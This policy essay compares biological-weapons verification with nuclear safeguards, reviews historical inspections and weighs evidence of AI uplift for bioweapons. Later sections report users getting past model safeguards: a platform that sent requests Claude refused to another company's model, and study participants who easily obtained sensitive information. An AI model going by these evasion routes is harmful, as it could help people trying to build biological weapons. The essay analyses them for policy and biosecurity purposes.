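When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can monitor how people use the model, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Researchers have repeatedly shown that users can get round these safeguards, but the company may be watching while they try. Only a handful of companies offer the most capable closed models, so a government can deal with all of them.

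Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people were running reduced versions of some leading ones on home computers, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Limits on chips do not help much, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

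Developers also can neither recall nor repair a model's open weights after release, as Ansari notes. Uranium, by contrast, can be moved out of the reach of potential thieves, as it was in 1994, when the United States flew about 600 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's agreement. Developers can reliably control an open model only before they publish it, when they can still test it, hold it back or leave hazardous data out of its training. After that, controls on closed models help only to the extent that those models are more capable than the best open one.

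Gomes nevertheless argues against restricting open models. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and most countries cannot train a leading model themselves, so open weights are one of the few ways for them to build their own AI services. If governments restrict open models, he expects users to move to informal channels and foreign providers that are even harder to supervise. This is a good argument against broad limits on general models, but a weaker one against limits on a small number of biological tools with clearly hazardous abilities, because very few people need those tools and developers could still approve access for those who do.

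Taken one at a time, the candidates compare with nuclear material as follows.

| Candidate | Necessary? | Few suppliers? | Visible? | Can someone bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes, one of them | Yes | Mostly; small hidden plants are hard to find | Not for a nuclear weapon |
| Synthetic DNA | For most new designs; not for natural organisms | No, dozens | Yes, to the supplier | Yes, while some suppliers do not screen |
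| Benchtop synthesisers | No, suppliers can deliver DNA | Yes | Yes, if owners must register | Yes |
| Contract and automated laboratories | No | Few automated ones; many others | Partly | Yes, with a laboratory and trained staff |
| Hazardous biological data | Often, for training specialised tools | No for public data; yes for new data | Only where access is managed | Yes for public data |
| Computing power, largest general models | Yes, to train one | Yes | Yes | Yes, by using a released model |
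| Computing power, biological AI tools | Yes, but little | No | Barely | Yes |
| Access to closed models | No | Yes | Yes, to the developer | Yes, where an open model is good enough |

None of the other candidates in the table can be controlled as well as enriched uranium. Synthetic DNA comes closest among the biological ones, because suppliers can inspect exactly what they sell and new designs usually depend on it. An agency that could monitor only one thing should probably monitor synthetic DNA. Several partial controls together would work better, since someone who avoids one may still face another, but they would not provide an inventory that shows when something is missing.

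### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

Supporters of an inspectorate can answer that the IAEA no longer relies on counting nuclear material alone. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked only the material that Iraq had declared, and they reported no diversion. After the war they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, and some of the work had taken place at a site they had been visiting.

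The agency responded in 1993 with a reform called Programme 93+2. Until then it had mainly checked whether a country's declarations were correct, and under the reform it would also check whether they were complete. It could take some of the new measures under its existing agreements, but others needed new consent from each state, and the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provided the text for that. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including the manufacture of certain equipment and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. About 140 states have such a protocol in force.

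Besides checking records of nuclear material, the agency's inspectors wipe surfaces and send the dust to laboratories, which can identify single particles of enriched uranium. Cochran quotes Miller's judgement that this sampling, standard since 1995, strongly deters operators from secretly making weapon-grade uranium in a declared plant. Analysts also study satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. They map the ways a country could obtain weapon material and look for signs of each. The IAEA (2022) describes this as giving more weight to the "State as a whole".

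This reply is partly persuasive. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a country without accounting for all its nuclear material. An agency could similarly compare a biology laboratory's purchases, publications, staff and buildings with its stated purpose, and take samples there. For AI, Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources as supplements to technical checks. They would also encourage whistleblowers, since a large AI project may involve hundreds of employees. That would work less well for a biological tool that a small team could train.

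But the newer methods have limits even in the nuclear field. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every hidden activity. A centrifuge plant able to make about one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and release almost nothing into the air. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and sampling became useful once inspectors knew where to go.

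Sampling also works unusually well for uranium, because highly enriched uranium does not occur in nature. If an operator says that its plant makes only reactor fuel, a particle of weapon-grade uranium found there contradicts that claim, and the operator has to explain it. A trace of a dangerous bacterium in a vaccine laboratory, however, is usually consistent with the laboratory's stated work. Tracing a sample to its source is also "far more complex" in biology than for radioactive material, according to Robert Rosner's preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016).

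The IAEA added these methods to material accounting, so when its analysts become suspicious, they can still check whether all the declared uranium is there. A biological agency would have the satellite images, papers and swabs without that check. Its inspectors could report that they had found no sign of a weapons programme, but they could not verify that all the material was accounted for.

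## Whether inspectors could tell a weapons programme from lawful research

Because biological inspectors cannot take a material balance, which compares measured stocks with records, they have to judge what a laboratory is for. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) offers no simpler test, because whether an organism is allowed under it depends on the organism's intended use.

Much of the work needed to develop a vaccine can also serve a weapon. Scientists developing an anthrax vaccine grow the bacterium, expose animals to it and check whether the vaccine protects them against different strains. Scientists developing an anthrax weapon might do all of this too, with the same equipment. The two projects become easier to tell apart later, when the weapon-makers produce far more of the bacterium than a vaccine would need and start filling bombs.

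Even a bomb can be hard to classify as either a weapon or defensive research. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet, without a live agent, to learn how to defend against the original. American officials considered this lawful, but some arms control specialists thought it broke the ban on means of delivery in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention.

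### Judging a laboratory by how it is run

*The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding (NTI, November 2025), is meant to avoid the need to prove intent. Auditors would rate each research or production site from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. The average rating would determine the site's tier. Tier 1 sites follow international norms. Tier 2 sites are probably peaceful but have uneven safety or security. Tier 3 sites clearly violate norms, conceal research or cannot explain some of their work. At Tier 4 sites, strong circumstantial evidence suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify an international investigation.

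Under the proposal, a government could accept a poor rating and fix the problem, because the rating is not an accusation of making weapons. Inspectors could also act on dangerous carelessness without having to show that anyone meant harm.

But averaging the ratings could hide the sites that matter most. The table compares two imaginary laboratories, with invented scores based on what auditors could see.

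| Indicator | What auditors look for | Well-run secret weapons laboratory | Honest but poor laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Dangerous agents without a good reason; weak containment | 4 | 3 |
| Executive oversight | Safety committee, training, senior supervision | 1 | 3 |
| Negligence | Missing records, safety plans or staff checks | 1 | 3 |
| Transparency | Refused audits, hidden protocols, vague aims | 3 | 2 |
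| Average | | 2.25 | 2.75 |

The lawful laboratory gets the worse average score. Bijl and colleagues assume that missing safety and security measures can imply intent, but a competent weapons programme has its own reasons to train staff, keep records and prevent leaks. An agency could instead judge each laboratory by its worst score on any indicator. That would flag the weapons laboratory in this example, but also many lawful ones that score badly on a single indicator.

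Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the BWC has no trained auditors, data systems or evaluation rules for such a scheme, and that governments would have to agree on what counts as "negligence" in countries with very different resources. Combining safety with security can also blur the line between an accident and a violation. The framework would probably be more useful for deciding which laboratories need help or a closer look than for identifying a weapons programme.

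### What visitors saw in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then committed the largest known violation of it. In the early 1970s, as countries negotiated and signed the treaty, Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme. They moved much of it into Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that also made real medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

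Western governments suspected a violation, especially after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979, but badly underestimated the size of the Soviet programme. They learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team of their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

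The team saw a good deal, but at Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories and argued with them over access to a chamber built for testing explosive release. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox virus, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts described test chambers as equipment for agricultural research. The team saw no finished weapon but left convinced that the programme was offensive, which Soviet officials continued to deny.

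These visitors could recognise a weapons programme partly because Pasechnik had told them where to look and what to ask. The evidence was also physically large, and the staff had not all learned the same cover story. A team with randomly chosen sites, better-prepared hosts and no informant would have had a much harder task. The visitors also saw only the civilian side of the programme.

An inspection can clear a country only if the inspectors' own government is willing to accept the result. In December 1991, a Soviet team visited four American sites. One member, Ken Alibek, was then a senior Biopreparat official and moved to the United States the following year. He later wrote that the trip persuaded him the Americans had no offensive programme, but that his superiors wanted a report saying they did.

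In September 1992, after Boris Yeltsin had admitted to the Soviet programme, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits. Teams went to civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited Western sites, including some belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Visits to military biological laboratories were to follow, but the three governments could not agree on the terms. The visits stopped, and Russia never opened those laboratories under the agreement.

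### How inspectors exposed Iraq's programme

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the right to search the country for banned weapons. In August 1991, Iraq told the first biological team that it had done only a small amount of military research. The next month inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated desert site that had been Iraq's main factory for biological agents. Iraq said the site made animal feed, and it really did produce feed there. The heavy security and widely spaced buildings looked odd for a feed factory, but the inspectors found nothing that disproved Iraq's story.

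Trade records did more to expose the programme than the visits had. UNSCOM asked foreign governments and suppliers what Iraq had bought, and learned that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said its hospitals needed the medium to diagnose patients, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted nearly two centuries. Much of it had come in large drums, while hospitals normally buy small packages because the medium spoils once opened. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes.

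On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them, and UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

The Iraqi case shows that a kind of material accounting can work in biology if inspectors count what a programme buys instead of what it grows. It helped that Iraq imported its growth medium, had very little legitimate demand for it, and needed a lot for its weapons programme. In a country with a large biotechnology industry, 17 tonnes could go unnoticed among ordinary purchases. UNSCOM also had far greater powers than any government has accepted voluntarily, and it still took four years to obtain Iraq's first admission.

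Gaps in Iraq's records had pointed to a real weapons programme in 1995, but by 2003 they reflected little more than missing paperwork. Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and could not produce records to prove it. Many governments took the remaining gaps as evidence of hidden stocks, but American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found none.

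### Twenty-one measures and the trial inspections

While UNSCOM was searching Iraq, BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. They set up the group in 1991 and received its report in September 1993, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022).

VEREX evaluated 21 possible measures. Twelve could take place away from the site, such as monitoring scientific publications, comparing trade data, exchanging declarations and studying satellite images. The other nine required access to the site and included interviews, equipment inspections, records audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring. For each measure, the experts considered its cost, how it might affect research and commercial secrets, and how well it could distinguish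 prohibited from permitted work.

The experts found no single measure that was good enough alone. They concluded that combinations of measures would make the treaty more effective, but warned that some of the technology was immature or hard to buy. This cautious endorsement fits what happened in Iraq, where the visits, the trade records and a defector each supplied information the others could not. The experts' brief was scientific and technical, so they did not say how much certainty was enough, which is a political judgement.

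Several governments then tested on-site measures in practice inspections. Britain ran some at its own sites, including a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial at a large vaccine factory. British officials concluded that experienced inspectors could judge whether a site's work matched its stated purpose by combining interviews, records and equipment checks. They also thought a company could protect its secrets if it controlled how inspectors saw sensitive areas.

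American officials drew the opposite lesson. Their government had long held that nobody could verify the BWC effectively. They argued that a violator could clean up or move its work before inspectors arrived, while an honest company might reveal valuable secrets and still be suspected. Revill and colleagues write that the United States, which rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, also wanted to protect information about its biodefence work.

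The trials could not settle the disagreement. They were a fair test of whether inspectors would disrupt a lawful plant or expose its secrets, and the results were mostly encouraging. They were a much weaker test of how often inspectors would miss a hidden programme, because the hosts had none to hide. The Soviet and Iraqi cases are better evidence of that, and in both, inspectors did poorly until someone gave them information from outside the site.

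### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 17,000 institutions worldwide do relevant biological work and 10 of them hide a weapons programme. Suppose also that an agency's check catches 90 percent of hidden programmes and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful institutions. These figures are invented for illustration, and the check is probably better than any that exists.

The agency would flag 9 of the 10 hidden programmes (90%) and about 170 of the 16,990 lawful institutions (1%). Only about 1 flag in 20 would be right, even though the check makes few mistakes, because lawful institutions outnumber hidden programmes by 1,699 to 1.

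A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently would confirm about 8 of the 9 real programmes and wrongly confirm about 2 of the 170 lawful institutions as weapons programmes. The table compares this with less favourable arrangements.

| How the agency decides | Hidden programmes flagged (of 10) | Lawful institutions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
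| One check | 9 | 170 | 5% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 8.1 | 1.7 | 83% |
| Two checks must agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | 85 | 9% |
| Either of two independent checks is enough | 9.9 | 338 | 3% |

As with the warning signals that police might pool, almost all of the benefit of combining checks depends on their being independent of each other. A biodefence laboratory may buy unusual supplies and work behind high security for lawful reasons, so purchase records and satellite images might both flag it. An unannounced interview with junior staff would be a more independent check because it draws on a different kind of evidence. This is why the Koltsovo technicians were useful to the visitors.

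Requiring two checks to agree would also cause the agency in the example to miss about 2 weapons programmes instead of 1, and many more if a good cover story could defeat both checks.

False alarms take up scarce inspections. The protocol drafted in 2001 allowed at most 120 visits a year. At that rate, an agency would need about 18 months to visit the 179 institutions flagged by one check, and more than 140 years to visit all 17,000. It would have to use less demanding checks first and save inspections for the cases that remained. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) similarly recommend that analysts begin with information gathered from a distance, and that inspectors take more intrusive steps only if the evidence or a complaint from another government justifies them.

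### President Trump's AI verification system

AI might make the first, cheap check much broader. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and accused many countries of continuing risky research.

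Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called Trump's announcement unexpected. It appeared to reverse more than two decades of US reluctance to discuss verification. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

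The American delegation returned to the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The first of three discussion questions on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" According to The Trench, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual BWC declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and improve the screening of DNA orders. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. Most of the uses he listed would help national authorities but would not show one government whether another is cheating.

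BWC members discussed verification again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, records that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. The reports mention no American proposal for an AI system. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on most of the topics that future verification talks might cover, and the group had scheduled its final session for 7–11 December 2026.

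There is still no published American design to assess, but others have described what such a system might do. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the most immediate use is analysis without site visits. Software could read and compare declarations and public information in many languages, and point out omissions or contradictions. Zakaria and Naik would add satellite images, trade and financial data, patents and reports of disease outbreaks. For inspectors on site, they suggest portable DNA sequencers and sensors that detect organisms in air or water.

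In Iraq, UNSCOM spent months collecting sales records from suppliers. Software that compared import data with hospital demand might have flagged the 39 tonnes of growth medium much sooner, but inspectors would still have needed to get the records from foreign companies and governments.

Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for SIPRI, report that only 60 of the BWC's 189 members filed a declaration every year from 2020, and that 35 had never filed one by mid-2025. They attribute this mainly to a lack of staff and administrative capacity, so a missing declaration is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Even a complete declaration is not strong evidence that a state has no programme, since the Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while it was hiding its own.

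Smith and colleagues regard AI verification for biology as "largely conceptual". Software could flag patterns for human analysts to examine, but they do not think it could decide whether a country has broken the BWC. Social media posts, unreviewed scientific papers and genetic data are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited research. The treaty also has no body that could examine the software's findings, hear the accused government's objections and decide what to do. They warn that AI could make disagreements worse without agreed standards for choosing data and testing models.

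Evidence from export controls shows that publicly available AI assistants often misjudge whether a product needs a licence, even when given the official control lists and a description of the product. Judging a laboratory's purpose is harder, because it lacks the written rules and right answers that licensing decisions have.

AI looks more promising inside laboratories that cooperate. Many laboratories already keep digital records of samples, supplies, equipment and who enters which room. Software can learn what is normal from these records, then flag supplies that do not match the approved project or an unusual withdrawal of samples. Smith and colleagues describe this as a way to direct human attention. It could help a laboratory catch an employee who is stealing material, but it would offer little protection against a government that controlled the laboratory and could falsify or withhold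 the records.

Trump's promise of a system "everyone can trust" also depends on who builds it. Russian and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an accusation based on American software they could not examine. If the United States opened the software to inspection, a government hiding a weapons programme could study what the software detected and avoid it. An international agency could keep some methods secret, as tax authorities do with their audits, but only if members trusted the agency.

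### Whether imperfect checks are still worth having

Supporters of verification reply that inspections can succeed without finding every programme if they make cheating risky and expensive enough that some governments decide against it and others have to settle for smaller programmes. Zakaria and Naik accept that nobody can verify all biological research, but they include deterrence among the aims of verification and would rank measures by comparing their deterrent effect with their cost.

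A modest chance of exposure adds up over time. If a programme has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year, and the chances are independent, its chance of exposure within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Hiding a programme also costs money. Iraq ran a real animal-feed business at Al Hakam, and the Soviet Union maintained a civilian industry as cover. The more elaborate the cover, the more people know about it, and any of them may defect and expose the programme, as Pasechnik did.

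The reply is strongest for programmes like those two, which needed factories, large purchases and hundreds or thousands of staff. It is weaker for a small team working on a contagious agent, which does not require the same bulk production because it spreads from person to person. A small team buys less, has fewer members who might defect and can work in an ordinary laboratory. Its yearly chance of exposure might then be 1 percent instead of 10 percent, or less than 10 percent over ten years.

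Under Zakaria and Naik's scheme, only the investigation of an outbreak can lead to an official finding of non-compliance. That would be too late to stop an attack. The Iraqi case suggests that the requirement is also too strict, since UNSCOM exposed a weapons programme without an outbreak to investigate.

Critics also worry that weak inspections could give a violator a clean record to show the world. The concern is reasonable, since the IAEA's inspections gave Iraq such a record before 1991. A biological agency could reduce this danger by stating which sites its inspectors visited, what the hosts refused to show them and which questions remained open, and by never certifying that a country had no weapons programme.

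## Whether AI gives the means to individuals or mainly to states

Even accurate inspections would mostly cover institutions that a government runs or licenses. If AI lets an untrained person make a weapon in a rented room, inspectors would seldom look in the right place, and police would need warnings that a network like Interpol could pass on. If AI mainly helps governments that already employ biologists, a police network would help little, because the police work for the government that has the weapon. Trained biologists who act alone or in small groups fall between these cases, and they are a matter for the police even when they work in laboratories that inspectors might visit.

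Researchers have measured AI's help to untrained people far more carefully than its help to experts, and no one has published a measurement of what it adds to a state programme.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on untrained people is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

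Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose from the stock list. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

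AI users did somewhat better on partial progress. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than of the others completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

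In the same model, the estimated effect on completing all three central tasks is only 1.32. Compounding the 1.42 estimate over the three tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, which is too high, probably because AI helped with some tasks more than others and because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest gain. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use for assembling DNA. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier AI users had no more success at growing cells than lighter ones. Better models would reduce some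 of these problems, and practice would reduce others.

The result surprised people who study the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers predictions by 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result, according to one of the trial's authors in a post for METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems.

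The trial may overstate what novices could do on their own, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It may also understate what a determined person could do with more than eight weeks and the freedom to study at home. Its larger weakness is that participants mostly used older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

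Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The METR post recommends running one about every six months. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million, but according to the post, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

### Tests on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

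A ratio like this does not show how good the novices became. It could describe a rise from 5 percent of answers correct to 21 percent, or from 20 percent to 83 percent, and the second would be far more worrying. Zhang also found that the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. AI systems that can carry out long computer tasks with little direction may therefore remove the limit set by the novice's skill at using the model, but a person would still have to do the laboratory work.

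Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers give their models, are a weaker guide than they used to be to what has changed. According to the METR post, o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the Active Site trial began, yet novices with access to it gained little. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), finds that many biology tests are no longer informative. In the tests that still separate stronger models from weaker ones, recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. These gains are a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new laboratory trial than in the 2025 trial, though the size of the increase is a guess.

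### What trained people gain

Experts might gain more than novices from the same model, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. But most of the evidence comes from written exercises.

In early 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about creating a biological threat. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more. Anthropic found a clearer effect in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

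No published trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. The METR post explains that such a trial would be much harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the research itself could be dangerous.

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first AI-designed viruses. They had used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete virus genomes, whereas earlier tools had designed single proteins. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. The virus was a very simple one, and it still took specialists with a good laboratory to find the designs that worked. For now, this ability belongs to the kind of team that a university or a government can assemble.

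### How developers rate their own models

OpenAI's safety rules also distinguish between novices and experts. A model rated "High" for biology could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and one rated "Critical" could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" and added safeguards. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The rating therefore reflects how much uncertainty OpenAI was willing to accept, so the Active Site trial, which was under way that month, does not contradict it.

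Anthropic's concern has moved towards skilled users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. In its June 2026 system card (the safety document released with a new model), it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

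Developers make these ratings themselves, largely from tests that outsiders cannot repeat. They have reasons to understate a danger that would delay a product, and perhaps to overstate the product's power. Still, a company's admission that its model could help well-resourced attackers is more believable because the company then has to pay for safeguards that annoy its customers.

### Requests linked to state laboratories

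The same Anthropic document, published in September 2026, gives the first detailed public account by an AI company of possible misuse for biological weapons. It describes five cases, several tied to state institutions or programmes.

In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used another company's model for requests that Anthropic's model, Claude, would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

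Another researcher used Claude for weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of safeguards on the stronger models, this researcher could use only two weaker ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with data and study design. A third user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a state-associated laboratory's grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The other two cases involved toxins and state-supported research, and one of those researchers told Claude to describe certain agents vaguely in progress reports.

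Only the first two cases show the safeguards limiting anyone. The smallpox-family application went through, and the safeguards largely did not impede the toxin work, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons and these users were experts studying something new.

None of the cases proves that anyone was making a weapon. All five projects could have medical uses, and the toxin researcher in the fourth case was explicitly looking for painkillers and other drugs. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

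Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the document before publication, went further than Anthropic did. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He may be right about some of them, but the published details do not establish it. Anthropic compares the problem to the Soviet network Biopreparat, where thousands of scientists believed their work was basic or defensive research.

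The cases are also a poor guide to how many state laboratories and lone individuals seek this help, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. Its investigators are also more likely to notice state-linked users from countries where it does not offer Claude, since even using it there breaks the rules. A lone amateur who runs an open-weight model at home would not appear in its records. The account does show that skilled scientists in state-linked laboratories want the best models badly enough to hide who they are.

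### What earlier attackers managed

Individuals and groups tried biological attacks long before chatbots existed. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to influence a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The police learned that the outbreak was deliberate only about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides.

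Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and a fortune estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone, and the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 came from a harmless vaccine strain. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 used a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

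The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, which made them deadlier than any of the cult's biological attacks. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist the FBI blamed, had worked with anthrax for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, the material and a laboratory, and a chatbot could have told him little.

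These cases are too few to yield a rate, but they suggest who outside government would gain most from AI. A lone amateur would still lack a laboratory and practice, and an experienced insider doesn't need the help. Aum had money, patience and a few half-trained scientists, but mainly lacked good judgement about biology. A competent AI adviser might give a similar group some of that judgement. Aum was also well suited to international policing. It recruited in Russia, owned a sheep station in Australia and sought equipment in the United States, so police in several countries each had some of the relevant information.

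### Why people still disagree

People who expect AI to help novices soon point mainly to trends. Models have improved since the 2025 trial, users are getting more practice, and automated laboratories may eventually do the bench work. One result of the trial also supports their view. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow human cells, which experts had thought would be hard without a teacher, so some of the skills thought to be a barrier to misuse may be easier to learn than biologists believe.

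Sceptics reply that growing cells was the easy part, and hardly anybody finished the whole sequence even with a free laboratory. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, has long argued that know-how is held by teams that have worked together and is hard to pass on in writing. Even state programmes with thousands of staff struggled with problems they could not solve from their own documents. Aum's failures fit this view. It would be much less convincing if a new trial found that a large share of novices could complete the work with a 2026 model.

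Others think both sides focus on the wrong people. A trained team starts much closer to success, so a little help may matter more to it than a lot of help would to amateurs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, starting with 1,000 untrained people who try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and 10 trained people or teams, each with a 1 in 100 chance.

| | Expected successes, untrained | Expected successes, trained |
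|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| AI triples the chances of the untrained and raises those of the trained by a fifth | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| The same, but 20 times as many untrained people try | 0.60 | 0.12 |

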